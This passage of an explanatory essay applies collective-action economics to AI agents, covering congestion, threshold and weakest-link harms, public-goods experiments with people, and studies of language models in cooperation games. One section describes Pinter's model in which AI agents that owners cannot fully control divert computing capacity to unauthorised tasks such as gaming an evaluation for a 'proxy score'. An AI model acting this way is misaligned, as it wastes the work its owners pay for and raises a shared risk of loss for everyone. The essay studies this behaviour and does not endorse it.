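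Past expansions of capacity also help in estimating the rate. If the operator doubled its servers and the delay was back to its old level within a month, many people are waiting to join and the rate is probably high. Small accounts that already send as many requests as the system allows can't add more, so it also helps to count them.

The refill rate at airports is a poor guide to the rate for agents. To fill a gap, a small airline needs a plane, a crew and a gate, and the plane usually has to be somewhere else soon afterwards. A small principal needs only an account and some computing power, and can make another copy of its agent in minutes. This suggests that small principals would fill more of the gap, and much faster, wherever people are waiting to use the service. Deterrence is also harder with agents, because a large principal can't commit to staying aggressive the way an airline does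 by selling tickets a year ahead.

Hub airlines also gain from running their flights close together, which made it hard to tell a high private gain from a high refill rate. Most agents don't gain from acting at the same moment as their principal's other agents, so aggressive behaviour by a large principal should be easier to interpret.

A plane that stays away from a full runway leaves room for another. A large principal's restraint can also encourage others when the harm from agents isn't congestion. If a large firm stops its agents from posting false reviews, readers may come to trust reviews more, which makes a false review more valuable to anyone who still posts one. So before estimating the rate at which smaller principals will offset the restraint, it helps to identify what that restraint would make more attractive to them.

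The US government publishes the scheduled and actual times of most domestic flights and the airline that ran them, but no comparable public record links agents to their principals. An outsider can sometimes see how many new accounts opened after a large principal tightened its limits, but only the operator can tell how much load those accounts added.

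## Working out how harm grows with the number of aggressive agents

The 30 percent threshold on the booking system assumes that every aggressive assistant does 10 units of harm, however many others are aggressive. This makes large principals easy to predict. If two firms run 40 assistants each, both will restrain them, because for each assistant restrained a firm avoids 4 units of harm to itself and gives up 3 units of benefit, whatever the other firm does.

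Harm is often less regular than that. A queue grows faster as it fills, a server works normally until it crashes, and one stolen password can shut down a service. In such cases H depends on how many other agents are already aggressive, so a large principal's choice depends on what it expects the others to do.

### Harm that rises faster than the number of agents

The economist Arthur Pigou gave the standard example in 1920. Two roads join the same two towns. Travel time on the short road is proportional to the share of cars using it, so the trip takes half an hour with half the cars and an hour with all of them. The long road always takes an hour. Drivers who choose for themselves all take the short road, since it is never slower, and every trip takes an hour. If half of them took the long road, the average trip would take 45 minutes.

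*Bounding the Inefficiency of Route Control in Intelligent Transport Systems* (Roman and Turrini, 2021) uses these roads to study what happens when a few operators control the routes of all the cars and each minimises the travel time of its own fleet. Suppose there are k operators of equal size, and let X be the fraction of all cars on the short road and x the fraction that one operator puts there. Moving one more car to the short road saves that car 1 − X hours but delays the cars already there by X hours in total, of which x falls on the operator's own cars. The operator therefore stops adding cars when x = 1 − X. Since X = kx, each operator puts 1/(k + 1) of all the cars on the short road, and together they put k/(k + 1) there. The average trip takes X × X + (1 − X) × 1 hours, or 1 − k/(k + 1)².

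| Equal operators | Cars on the short road | Average trip (hours) | Excess over the best average | Excess if the short road's time rises with the fourth power of its traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0.75 | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 67% | 0.778 | 4% | 6% |
| 4 | 80% | 0.84 | 12% | 25% |
| 10 | 91% | 0.917 | 22% | 59% |
| Unlimited | 100% | 1 | 33% | 115% |

The threshold share now varies with X and equals (1 − X)/X, the time a car saves on the short road divided by the delay it causes there. When every car is on the short road, that road saves no time and the threshold is zero, so an operator of any size gains by sending its first few cars the long way. As cars leave the short road, the threshold rises, and each operator stops diverting cars when the threshold reaches that operator's share of the traffic there, 1/k.

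A large operator's restraint protects other people here. Suppose one operator runs 40 percent of the cars and individuals drive the rest, all on the short road. The operator does best by sending half its fleet the long way. Trips on the short road then take 0.8 hours instead of 1, which saves each individual 0.2 hours and the operator's cars 0.1 hours on average. An operator with only 2 percent of the cars would also send half of them the long way, whereas a firm with 20 percent of the booking assistants restrained none. These results assume a fixed number of cars. If faster trips attract new drivers, the refill rate applies as before.

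Each of two large operators sends some cars the long way whatever the other does, so neither holds back until the other acts. But each sends fewer when the other sends more. For every ten cars that one takes off the short road, the other puts five back, the same ratio that Brueckner and Van Dender found for two airlines. This gives each a reason to commit first. If one of two equal operators can fix its routes before the other chooses, it puts its whole fleet on the short road, and its rival then sends half its cars the long way. The first operator's trips average 0.75 hours and its rival's 0.875, compared with 0.778 for both if they choose at the same time.

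The same response can make a merger unattractive. If two of four equal operators merge, the average trip falls from 0.84 hours to 0.8125, but the merged fleet's own average rises to 0.875. Its two rivals move all their cars onto the short road and average 0.75. On the booking system the merging firms gained, because the others were already as aggressive as they could be. Here the gain goes to the operators that stay out, so a large principal may not form even where it would help everyone else. (Fewer route planners can also be worse for traffic in some settings, which matters for the choice of remedies.)

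### How far the road result carries

Roman and Turrini state their result as a bound on the price of anarchy, which is the average cost when operators choose for themselves divided by the lowest possible average cost. The excess percentages in the table are this ratio minus 1. They also found that, for a given number of operators, no division of the cars is worse than equal shares, though others can be just as bad. With two operators, any split that gives each at least a third of the cars leads to the same average cost as an equal split.

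Roman and Turrini present the bound as valid for any road network, but their proof doesn't establish that. It relies on an exact potential function, a quantity that changes by exactly as much as an operator's own cost whenever that operator changes its routes. Jacquot and Wan (2018), in *Routing Game on Parallel Networks*, point out that routing games have such a function when every player is infinitesimal, but not in general when a few players each split a large volume of traffic. Roman and Turrini's function is lowest when every car takes the short road, yet in their own example two operators put only two thirds of the cars there. The figures for Pigou's two roads are correct because they follow directly from each operator's choice, but for networks in general the bound is a conjecture.

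The bottom row of the table has stronger support. Jacquot and Wan proved that on networks of parallel roads, as the players become smaller and more numerous, their choices approach those of infinitely many tiny drivers. This holds even if drivers have different preferences and different routes open to them.

Roman and Turrini also ran an experiment with software that learns by trial and error. One, two or three agents controlled equal shares of the traffic over 100 rounds, each trying only to shorten its own fleet's trips. The roads formed a Braess network, in which a free link between two routes leads drivers to use the stretches that congest. The best possible total travel time was 150 and the worst was 200. The formula gives about 156 for two operators and 163 for three, and the trained agents settled close to the predicted totals. The experiment did not test larger numbers of operators,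 for which the formula predicts greater harm.

Their last result concerns drivers who can choose their operator. Suppose one operator has 80 percent of the cars and another has 20 percent. The small one puts its whole fleet on the short road, where trips take 0.6 hours. The large one sends half its fleet the long way, and its trips average 0.8 hours. Drivers therefore switch to the small operator until the two are equal in size, which raises the overall average from 0.76 hours to 0.778. If new operators could start up freely, each would attract drivers in the same way, and the average would rise towards an hour.

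This matters for platforms whose users can leave. A firm that owns its agents can keep 40 of them restrained for as long as restraint is profitable. But a platform that restrains its users' agents gives those users a reason to move to a smaller rival, and so loses the size that made restraint worthwhile.

### Harm that starts past a threshold

Suppose the booking system copes with up to 60 aggressive assistants and crashes if there are more. A crash does 5 units of damage to each of the 100 assistants, or 500 in total, and each assistant gains 3 by being aggressive. If the other 60 assistants are aggressive, a firm with 40 will restrain all of its own, because it gives up 120 in gains but avoids 200 in damage. This also spares everyone else the damage. The simple test wrongly predicts that the firm goes aggressive, because dividing the 500 among 100 assistants puts H at 5 and the threshold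 share at 60 percent, above the firm's 40 percent.

A firm with 39 assistants can't prevent the crash alone, so it restrains none of them unless it expects somebody else to hold back too. The firm with 40 can prevent the crash only until one newcomer arrives with an aggressive assistant. The system then crashes anyway, and the firm ends at −200 if it holds back and −80 if it joins in, so it releases all 40 at once. A firm with 50 assistants would start by restraining 40 and could restrain up to ten more if newcomers arrived.

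*Gains from switching and evolutionary stability in multi-player matrix games* (2013) analyses games of this type, in which a fixed number of cooperators secures a good for the whole group and extra cooperators add nothing. Defecting is dominant only if the good is worth no more to a member than what that member gives up by cooperating. On the booking system, avoiding a crash is worth 5 to an individual and restraint loses 3, so an individual who knew that exactly 39 other assistants were holding back would hold back too. An individual who was less certain would hold back only if the chance of being decisive seemed higher than 60 percent. A firm with ten assistants is more likely to be decisive, because its restraint prevents a crash whenever between 30 and 39 other assistants hold back.

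Perhaps nobody knows where the limit is. If the firm thinks the crash is equally likely to come at any number of aggressive assistants from 1 to 100, each one adds one percentage point to the chance of losing 500, an expected harm of 5. The firm with 40 assistants bears 2 of that harm and gains 3, so it goes aggressive. If an operator published the system's real limit, this firm might hold back instead.

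Olson's footnote about waiting applies here. Suppose two firms have 40 assistants each and 20 individuals are aggressive. Either firm can prevent the crash alone, and each would rather the other did. Each firm restrains either all its assistants or none, with the following results.

| | Other firm holds back | Other firm goes aggressive |
|---|---|---|
| Holds back | 0 | 0 |
| Goes aggressive | 120 | −80 |

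A firm that expects its rival to hold back will go aggressive. If neither can predict the other, in equilibrium each holds back with a probability of 40 percent, and the system crashes 36 percent of the time. Olson doubted that firms would keep making such a mistake. His doubt is reasonable for a booking system that comes back online the next day, since both firms would learn after a crash or two not to rely on each other. If the first crash is irreversible, they have no chance to learn from it.

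An agreement solves the problem more easily here than it did for the two firms with 20 assistants each in the original system. If each firm restrains 20 assistants, the system stays up and each gains 60. Neither wants to cheat, because releasing one more assistant would gain 3 and lose 200. They need a way to settle on the split and to check that the other is keeping to it. Researchers have tested language models in a similar collective-risk game.

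### Harm that a single agent can cause

Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, classified public goods by how people's contributions combine. The amount of an ordinary public good is the sum of the contributions. The amount of a weakest-link good is the smallest contribution, as when each person looks after one link of a chain, and the amount of a best-shot good is the largest contribution.

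Protection from harm that any one agent can cause is a weakest-link good. Suppose an assistant that attacks the booking system's database gains 3 and closes the system for everybody, so each assistant again loses 5. If nobody else attacks, the threshold share is 3/500, or 0.6 percent. Even an individual with one assistant has a 1 percent share, and so holds back. If somebody else does attack, another attack causes no further harm, so everyone else may as well attack too.

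A large principal's restraint therefore protects others only if all of them also hold back. If one individual would gain 6 from the attack, that person comes out ahead by 1 and the system closes. The firm with 40 assistants would bear 40 percent of the harm from its own attack, but its restraint would still prevent none of the harm. In *System Reliability and Free Riding*, Varian shows that reliability in the weakest-link case depends on whoever has the least to gain from it relative to the effort it takes, whereas in the ordinary case it depends on whoever has the most to gain.

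Adding members therefore has opposite effects in the two cases. Oliver and Marwell thought a larger group was more likely to include someone willing to provide a good for everyone, but it is also more likely to include someone willing to harm everyone. If one principal in a thousand would gain by attacking, a group of 100 has about a 10 percent chance of including such a principal, and a group of 1,000 has about a 63 percent chance.

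When members have similar stakes, weakest-link goods are easier to provide than ordinary public goods. Nobody can free ride, because a member who shirks lowers the benefit for everyone, including himself. Hirshleifer found that shortfalls are much smaller for weakest-link goods, and suggested that this explains why people behave so unselfishly in disasters, when a community's survival may depend on everyone doing their duty. Two large principals may still each delay restraining their agents, for fear that the other will attack and make their restraint useless. Varian notes that this problem disappears if they act in turn, because the first can restrain its agents knowing that the second will match it. A large principal can therefore help by restraining its agents early and publicly. *Smart contracts and reaction-function games* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion for players who commit to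 a rule for responding to one another. In weakest-link games, the rule that stands out is to match the lowest contribution.

The calculation changes if nobody attacks on purpose but each assistant has a 1 percent chance of bringing the system down by mistake. With 100 assistants, the chance of at least one accident is 63 percent. If the firm with 40 assistants makes its own perfectly safe, the chance falls to 45 percent, which protects everyone to some extent. But if each of the other 60 had a 10 percent chance of causing an accident, the system would almost certainly go down whatever the firm did. A large principal therefore gains less from being careful when the fringe is more careless.

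The waiting problem is worst for best-shot goods. Suppose the assistants exploit a flaw in the booking software, and any firm can write a fix for 120 that would spare each of the two large firms 200 in damage. One fix is enough, so the payoffs are those in the table above, each reduced by the 120 that an aggressive firm gained there. A firm gets −120 if it writes the fix, 0 if only the other firm writes it, and −200 if nobody does. Splitting the work no longer helps unless the firms can share the cost, because two halves of a fix made separately don't repair the flaw. Harrison and Hirshleifer tested all three kinds of good in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest-Link/Best-Shot Models of Public Goods*, with people who chose in turn. As the theory predicts, they found the least free riding for weakest-link goods and the most for best-shot ones.

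### A shared catastrophe and the agents' own goals

In all of these cases a person or firm decides how its agents behave, but the economist Gabor Pinter, of the Bank for International Settlements, models agents that owners cannot fully control. Each firm gives an AI agent some computing capacity, and the agent divides it between useful work and an unauthorised task, such as gaming an evaluation. The agent values the firm's expected profit, but also a "proxy score" from the unauthorised task that is worth nothing to the owner. As agents across the economy divert more capacity, a common loss that destroys part of everyone's output becomes more likely.

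A tiny agent ignores its own effect on this risk. Pinter then supposes that N equal controllers direct all the agents, each with a share α = 1/N of the firms. A controller diverts capacity until

ψ/(b₀ + b) = m × (γY/a) × [1 − ℓα + α(1 − ℓ)ea/γ]

where a is the capacity doing useful work, b is the capacity diverted and Y is output.

| Part of the equation | What it measures |
|---|---|
| ψ/(b₀ + b) | The proxy score from diverting one more unit of capacity, which shrinks as diversion grows |
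| m × γY/a | The business income lost by diverting that unit. Here γY/a is what useful capacity adds to output, and m is the fraction of income that firms expect to keep, given the risk |
| −ℓα | The wage effect. Labour receives a fraction ℓ of output |
| +α(1 − ℓ)ea/γ | The risk effect. Here e is the proportional fall in m for each extra unit diverted |

Useful AI work makes firms want more workers, which pushes up wages. A controller that serves many firms counts the higher wages they all pay, so it finds useful work less profitable and diverts more. The wages saved by diversion are a transfer from workers to firms, much as customers paid the high price in Olson's market. The same controller also counts the risk that diversion poses to all its clients' profits, which makes it divert less. This risk effect equals the clients' expected profits, mα(1 − ℓ)Y, times e.

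Both effects grow in proportion to α, so which is larger doesn't depend on the number of controllers. More concentrated control reduces diversion when e × a is greater than γℓ/(1 − ℓ), and increases it when e × a is smaller. In Pinter's illustrative economy, labour's share is 0.4 and γ is 0.2, so the break-even value is 0.133. Suppose the common loss would destroy half of output and would have an 18 percent chance of happening if agents diverted all their capacity. Independent agents then divert 34 percent of capacity and a single controller diverts 42.5 percent. If the risk rises five times as steeply, giving a 63 percent chance of the loss at full diversion, independent agents divert 38 percent and a single controller diverts only 23.5 percent. The risk effect weakens again once the loss is nearly certain, because a little more restraint then barely lowers its probability.

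Pinter asked four language models for plausible values of the main parameters. Their central estimates put e × a below 0.04. The break-even value in that version of the model is 0.15, so the estimates imply that concentrating control would increase diversion. They are guesses about a hypothetical software industry, so they are weak evidence about the size of the risk.

Pinter's controller is also a different kind of principal from the firms on the booking system. It directs the AI agents and shares their misplaced goal, since it adds their proxy scores to its clients' income. A human owner in the model gets nothing from the scores and, however large, would prefer no diversion, but cannot enforce that. Owners do choose how much capacity to install and, in one extension, how much to spend on checking their agents. Pinter's owners are too small to take the common risk into account in those choices,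 but an owner with a large share of the economy's AI capacity would have reason to.

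## Comparing the prediction with experiments and field evidence

Experimenters have often tested the threshold calculation's prediction that small players fail to hold back, but much less often whether large players restrain themselves.

Most of the experiments use the public goods game, in which players divide money between a private account and a shared pool. Each unit in the pool pays every player the same amount, known as the marginal per capita return. Keeping money corresponds to aggression and contributing corresponds to restraint. A player gains by contributing only if the return is above 1. On the booking system, the return on restraint is 0.1/3 = 0.033 for an individual and 4/3 = 1.33 for the firm with 40 assistants.

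### Groups of up to 100 people

Early experiments rarely had more than ten players, because laboratories were small and players had to be paid. Isaac, Walker and Williams (1994), in *Group size and the voluntary provision of public goods*, avoided both limits by letting students log in over several days or weeks and giving most of them extra course credit instead of cash. Their 87 experiments involved 1,908 students in groups of 4, 10, 40 and 100. With a return of 0.30, the groups of 40 and 100 contributed more than the groups of 4 and 10. With a return of 0.75, group size made no discernible difference. Three groups of 40 that played for cash in a single session contributed more than those playing for credit, so the form of payment doesn't explain the result.

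In *Group size effects in public goods provision*, an earlier study by two of the same researchers, the larger groups that did worse had a lower return per member. In the 1994 experiments, the return per member stayed the same as groups grew, so each contribution did more good in a larger group. This matches a booking system where every newcomer suffers the full 0.1.

Isaac and colleagues also tried a return of 0.03 in groups of 40. A token in the pool was worth only 1.2 to the whole group, and a contributor came out ahead only if the others gave, on average, more than 83 percent as much. Contributions fell steeply over the ten rounds, reaching zero in the one group that played for cash. The fall to zero looked like the collapse Olson expected in a latent group, but that is evidence from a single group.

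Weimann, Brosig-Koch and colleagues (2019) tested very low returns more thoroughly in *Public good provision by large groups*. They linked laboratories at four German universities so up to 100 people could play at once for cash. Each player received 1.20 euros in each of ten rounds and learned the group's average contribution after every round. The table gives contributions in five of their treatments as a percentage of what players had.

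| Group size | Return | First round | Tenth round | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.25 | 41.8 | 12.6 | 26.9 |
| 20 | 0.06 | 25.3 | 4.5 | 12.0 |
| 60 | 0.04 | 35.6 | 7.5 | 20.2 |
| 100 | 0.02 | 32.1 | 3.7 | 13.4 |
| 100 | 0.04 | 39.1 | 7.7 | 22.8 |

Doubling the return from 0.02 to 0.04 raised average contributions in groups of 100 from 13.4 to 22.8 percent, although both returns are tiny compared with what a contributor gives up. Increasing the group size from 60 to 100 also raised contributions, but by much less.

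To explain this, Weimann and colleagues subtract from the return the lowest value at which contributing would benefit the group, which is 1 divided by the group size. They interpret the difference as a measure of how obvious it is that everyone gains if everyone contributes. It is 0.01 both for 100 people with a return of 0.02 and for 20 people with a return of 0.06, and these groups contributed about the same. Schelling's k, the number who must contribute together before they gain, explains this result less well. It would be 50 of the 100 people and 17 of the 20, so the smaller group should have found cooperation much harder. The researchers devised their measure after seeing the first results, but they then tested it in eight new treatments, and a version of it fitted best in ten of their twelve regressions.

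For the booking system with 100 individuals, the measure is 0.033 − 0.01 = 0.023, the same as for 60 people with a return of 0.04. If people configured their assistants the way these students played, the assistants would show about 36 percent of the possible restraint at the start and 7.5 percent by the tenth round.

Weimann and colleagues conclude that Olson was wrong about large groups. They are right that many people contribute when a purely self-interested player would not, and that a group of 100 can do as well as a group of eight. But as their appendix explains, their game differs from the small groups Olson described. In the game, a self-interested player keeps everything whether the group has eight members or 100, whereas Olson thought that a member of a small group might gain from providing the good alone, or might respond to social pressure. Contributions in all the large groups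 had also fallen below 11 percent by the tenth round. The prediction therefore fits the eventual behavior of small principals fairly well, but fits their initial behavior poorly.

How quickly contributions fall may depend on how long players expect the game to last. Isaac and colleagues had groups of ten experienced players play longer games with a return of 0.30. Over 40 rounds, contributions fell from 57.5 percent to 6.8 percent. In the one group that played 60 rounds, they fell from 51 to 19.2 percent. In any given round, players with more rounds left contributed more, which suggests that they gave partly to encourage others and stopped when few rounds remained. A booking system has no announced last round, so voluntary restraint could last longer there than in a ten-round game.

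Individuals also differed widely. In the 1994 groups of 100, between 35 and 40 percent of the students gave nothing in the last round, while 15 to 20 percent gave everything. Some of those who gave nothing had failed to log in, which counted as keeping their tokens. A fringe of small principals may likewise include a minority who restrain their agents regardless of what the others do.

### When one member gains by contributing

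None of those experiments had a privileged player, because the return was always below 1. *Public Goods Provision and Sanctioning in Privileged Groups* (Reuben and Riedl, 2009) compared ordinary groups with groups in which contributing was some members' own best choice. In some groups of each kind, members could pay to punish each other.

Privileged groups had trouble getting their other members to contribute. When punishment was possible, ordinary groups used it to raise everyone's contributions, but privileged groups used it less effectively. Their members directed less of it at the worst free riders, and those they punished raised their contributions by less. Reuben and Riedl concluded that privileged groups are not as privileged as they first seem.

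Glöckner, Irlenbusch and colleagues (2009), in *Leading with(out) Sacrifice?*, studied teams in which one member had a stronger incentive to contribute than the rest. In one setting this strong member still lost by contributing, and in the other contributing was that member's dominant choice. The others were more inclined to cooperate in the first setting, where the strong member was making a sacrifice.

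This makes it harder for a large principal to lead by example. The firm with 40 assistants restrains them because it gains 1 on each, and small principals who understand that have less reason to admire the firm or follow it. Neither experiment shows how much the others would have given if the strong member had given nothing, so neither can be used to calculate a refill rate. But if even 11 individuals who had been holding back out of decency no longer did so once they saw that the firm gained from restraint, they would wipe out its gain, as 11 newcomers would.

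If the firm also restrained the 20 assistants that handle urgent bookings, it would lose 2 units on each, or 40 in total. This visible sacrifice might lead others to follow its example. Each individual who did would spare the firm 4 units of damage, so it would need ten followers to break even.

### Military alliances

Field evidence on large members comes mostly from alliances and from the airline studies, which favour the prediction only slightly. In *An Economic Theory of Alliances* (1966), Olson and the economist Richard Zeckhauser treated deterrence as a collective good, since weapons that deter an attack on one ally also deter attacks on the others. A large country has more to protect, so it buys more deterrence, and its small allies get most of what they want free. The theory predicts that large members will spend a larger share of their national income on defence, and NATO's 1964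 figures showed that they tended to do so.

The tendency weakened soon afterwards. In a 2001 review of the research, Todd Sandler and Keith Hartley traced the change to the late 1960s, when NATO began to rely less on the threat of immediate nuclear retaliation and planned to fight with conventional forces first. A nuclear threat protects all the allies, but tanks and infantry mainly protect the territory where they are stationed. A small country therefore kept more of the benefit of its own spending and had more reason to spend.

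NATO estimates that in 2025 Poland spent about 4.5 percent of its national income on defence and the United States about 3.2 percent. Poland has an economy a small fraction the size of America's, but it borders both Ukraine and Russian territory. The share of the benefit that returns to the spender helps to explain this order, which economic size alone would have predicted wrongly.

In alliance data, a high share of income spent on defence is weak evidence that a country is paying for a collective good out of self-interest, because countries also spend on defence for other reasons. The United States, for example, has commitments in Asia, and NATO members press one another to meet agreed targets.

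### Language models with selfish or collective instructions

Willis and colleagues ran the most relevant experiment on group size for AI agents. They asked three models, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini, to devise strategies for three games. Half of the requests called for a "Collective" strategy, using words such as "altruistic" or "prosocial", and half for a "Selfish" one, using words such as "opportunistic". The model described its strategy in plain language and then turned it into code. This produced 9,216 programs, which could play in large groups without calling a model on every move.

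Each game lasts 20 rounds, and a player sees only how many of the others cooperated in the previous round.

- In the public goods game, a player keeps 1 unit or contributes it to a pool that doubles and is split equally.
- In the collective risk game, everyone receives 2 units if at least half of the players give up 1.
- In the common pool game, each player takes either a modest share or twice as much from a stock that regrows. If everyone takes the larger share from a full stock, nothing is left to regrow.

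Willis and colleagues then simulated 512 users, each with one assistant defined by a model and an attitude. In each generation, the assistants played in random groups of 4 or, in a separate experiment, 64. Each user then compared results with one randomly chosen peer and might copy that peer's model and attitude, with a probability of 50 percent if the two had done equally well, rising to 73 percent if the peer had done better by the widest possible margin. Occasionally a user switched model or attitude at random. The researchers ran the simulation 100 times for 2,000 generations each and averaged the last 100 generations of each run.

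| Game | Collective users, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 4 | Collective users, groups of 64 | Welfare, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 40% | 65% | 11% | 4% |
| Collective risk | 18% | 57% | 9% | 23% |
| Common pool | 56% | 91% | 19% | 15% |

Welfare is the players' total earnings, scaled from 0 for the worst possible total to 100 percent for the best. In groups of 64, Selfish setups took over in all three games and most of the possible gains were lost. Groups of 4 kept a large minority of Collective users in the public goods game and a majority in the common pool game. In the collective risk game, Collective users became scarce even in small groups, though welfare was more than twice as high as in large ones.

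The groups of 4 are not privileged groups. In the public goods game, a contributed unit returns 2/4 = 0.5 to its contributor in a group of 4 and 2/64 = 0.03 in a group of 64, so a user with one assistant loses by contributing in either. A principal gains by contributing to the doubling pool only if it has more than half of the assistants, but in the collective risk game exactly half is enough. A principal with 32 of 64 assistants could give up 32 units, meet the target without help and receive 64 units.

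Small groups did better for other reasons. Willis and colleagues point to luck in the matching. If half of all users are Collective, a Collective user's three partners will all be Collective one time in eight, and such a group does so well that others copy its members. With 63 partners this essentially never happens. Players in small groups can also see the effect of each player's actions, which is how Olson distinguishes intermediate groups from latent ones. In the common pool game, one greedy player among three modest ones reduces the next round's stock by 16 percent, while one among 63 reduces it by less than 1 percent. Strategies that respond to the stock can react to the larger drop but will hardly change after the smaller one.

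Models also respond differently to an instruction to be selfish. In the common pool game with groups of 4, Gemini's two setups made up 84 percent of the final population, and nearly half of those were Selfish. Welfare was still 91 percent because Gemini's Selfish strategies cooperated a good deal. In groups of 64, even a group made up entirely of Gemini's Collective strategies achieved only about half of the possible welfare. GPT's Selfish strategies, which often defect, ended with 65 percent of the large-group population in the public goods game and 80 percent in the collective risk game.

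The contrast between small and large groups remained after changes to the simulation. Having each user play 16 games per generation instead of 4 made almost no difference. Making users quicker to copy successful peers generally reduced the number of Collective users further.

### Language models without a stated goal

Many principals never tell an agent whether to be selfish, so the model's default behavior matters too. In *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025), Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues had seven copies of a model play a public goods game for 15 rounds without suggesting any goal. Each agent received 20 tokens a round, and contributions to the pool were multiplied by 1.6. Each round, agents could also choose whether to join a group whose members could reward and punish one another.

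Four conventional models contributed between 13.7 and 18.7 of their 20 tokens on average. Models trained to reason at length before answering contributed between 5.4 and 12.6. The lowest contributor, OpenAI's o1-mini, gave a quarter of its tokens or less in 69 percent of cases. A principal would have needed five of the seven agents in the group to gain from contributing, so the conventional models gave generously where a self-interested principal with fewer than five agents would not have.

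Those models are now old, and the difference may not be general. *Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows* (Kumar, Bharathwaj and Jurgens, 2026) tested 41 openly available models in six games and found reasoning versions no less cooperative on average, though the estimate is imprecise. The type of game mattered far more. Models came close to the best outcome for the group in 64 percent of weakest-link games, where Hirshleifer expected little free riding, but in only 2.4 percent of public goods games. Group size had no credible effect, but it varied only within a narrow range.

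*Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, October 2026) tests whether models adjust their cooperation to what is at stake. Six players start with 40 units apiece and play ten rounds, and in every round a player pays nothing, 2 units or 4 units towards a joint target of 120. If the group misses the target, a catastrophe wipes out all the players' savings with a known probability. When that probability is below 50 percent, the group does best if nobody contributes. When it is above 50 percent, the group does best by reaching exactly 120, for instance with 20 units from each player. In the original experiment with people, groups never reached the target when the risk was 10 percent and reached it half the time when the risk was 90 percent.

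The table shows the average amount each player contributed when all six players were copies of one model. In the "own payoff" columns, the model was told to care only about its own final cash.

| Model | No risk, standard prompt | No risk, own payoff | 10% risk, own payoff | 90% risk, own payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 0.3 | 19.8 | 20.2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 1.4 | 20.2 | 20.0 |
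| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.0 | 0.2 | 7.7 | 20.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.0 | 4.8 | 6.4 | 10.1 |
| Grok 4.20 | 37.4 | 36.7 | 36.7 | 38.7 |
| Best for the group | 0 | 0 | 0 | 20 |

With the standard prompt, four of the five models contributed to preventing a catastrophe that could not happen. Telling them to care only about their own payoff mostly stopped this, but only GPT-5.6 Luna then went from giving little at low risk to giving its full share at high risk. A very cautious player might contribute at a risk of 10 percent, so Claude's and Gemini's contributions at that level aren't necessarily mistakes. However, several models correctly answered which choice paid more on average, and then contributed the same amount regardless.

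Agents therefore don't automatically act in their principal's interest. Huynh and colleagues placed each model in a group with five scripted partners who always gave their fair share. When missing the target carries a 90 percent risk of loss, the model does far better by giving 20 units, because its own contribution decides whether the group reaches the target. Gemini did so every time. Qwen gave 2 units in each of the first nine rounds and nothing in the last, so the group almost always missed the target by 2 units. Qwen's expected payoff was about 2, but giving 2 more units in the last round would have guaranteed it 20. A large principal that wants restraint should limit what its agents can do rather than rely on them to work out that restraint would leave them better off.

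Most models gave less as more of the other seats went to Grok, which gives far too much. GPT-5.6 Luna gave 10.5 units when playing with five Grok players, about half its usual amount. Olson's "exploitation" of the great by the small can therefore occur among agents even when their principals never asked for it.

### Comparing oneself with rivals

In the collective-risk game, a player who contributes less than another member of the same group earns more than that member, whether or not the group reaches its target. Huynh and colleagues simulated what happens when agents copy those that earn more. In a population of only six agents, where agents could copy only members of their own group, copying favoured Qwen, the lowest contributor. At a risk of 90 percent, groups reached the target 47 percent of the time, compared with 76 percent if the model had been picked at random. In a population of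 30, spread over many overlapping groups, copying favoured Gemini's exact fair share at moderate and high risk. Population size also changes who plays with whom, so whom agents compare themselves with is only part of the explanation.

A large principal can make the same mistake. When the firm with 40 assistants restrains them, it ends at −6 per assistant while its smaller rivals end at −3. A manager who judges the firm by its rivals would conclude that restraint has failed and copy them, which would leave the firm at −7. The threshold calculation assumes that a principal compares its result with what it would have got by acting differently. Trials in separate cities would allow that comparison, whereas a ranking of firms on the same service would make restraint look like the worse choice.

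This also limits what we can learn about large principals from the simulation by Willis and colleagues. Its users copy whoever earns more, so giving one user 40 of the 64 assistants would not be a fair test unless that user could choose based on the total earnings of its own assistants.

### An experiment with one large principal

None of these studies gives one principal many agents and pays it their combined earnings. The mixed groups in *Cooperation Without Adaptation* come closest, since up to five of the six players are copies of one model, but each copy plays for itself. The experiments on privileged people give a single player a large principal's payoffs, but that player has no agents to configure.

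The strategies from Willis and colleagues would make a direct test fairly easy. Suppose 64 agents play the public goods game. One principal controls a block of them, and each of the others has its own principal. The large principal chooses a configuration for its whole block and keeps the block's total earnings. The table shows what the large principal gets back for each unit its agents contribute, and what the threshold calculation predicts.

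| Agents controlled | Pool doubles | Pool quadruples |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.25, keeps | 0.5, keeps |
| 24 | 0.75, keeps | 1.5, contributes |
| 40 | 1.25, contributes | 2.5, contributes |

The middle row matters most because the principal has the same agents and the same share of the group in both columns, and only the harm done by keeping money changes. If its block contributed equally in both, the cause would be the model's default behavior, not the principal's interest. With the quadrupling pool, a block of 24 that contributes everything gives up 24 units a round and gets back 36, while the other 40 agents each receive 1.5 units without giving anything in return.

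Two comparisons would rule out other explanations. In one, each of the 24 agents would belong to a different principal, to check that shared ownership makes the difference. In the other, the agents would learn that they share an owner but would still play for their own earnings. This would test whether group membership alone changes their behaviour, since people are known to favour members of their own group even when the groups are arbitrary, and models may do the same.

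The researchers should record the principal's choice of configuration separately from what the agents then do, since Qwen's missing final payment would otherwise look like a principal's decision to free ride. They should also run the game once with the small principals' strategies fixed and once with those principals free to change them, and calculate the refill rate from the difference. Half of the large principals could see their rivals' earnings after each round, while the other half saw only their own results under each configuration they had tried. Comparing the two groups would show how often seeing rivals' earnings leads a principal above the threshold to abandon restraint.

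The game should run for many more than ten rounds, without an announced end. Human players contribute substantially in early rounds whatever their return, so a short experiment would understate the difference between small and large principals.

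## Choosing a remedy when no principal is large enough

If the large firm on the booking system had 25 assistants instead of 40, it would gain 3 units from each aggressive assistant and lose only 2.5 from the damage. It would stop restraining them, and all 100 assistants would flood the system. With 40 assistants, the firm would also stop restraining them if it expected a refill rate above 25 percent. Restraint then has to come from a price on the damage, a limit on the total, the courts, whoever controls access, or a merger that creates a larger firm.

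### Charging for the damage

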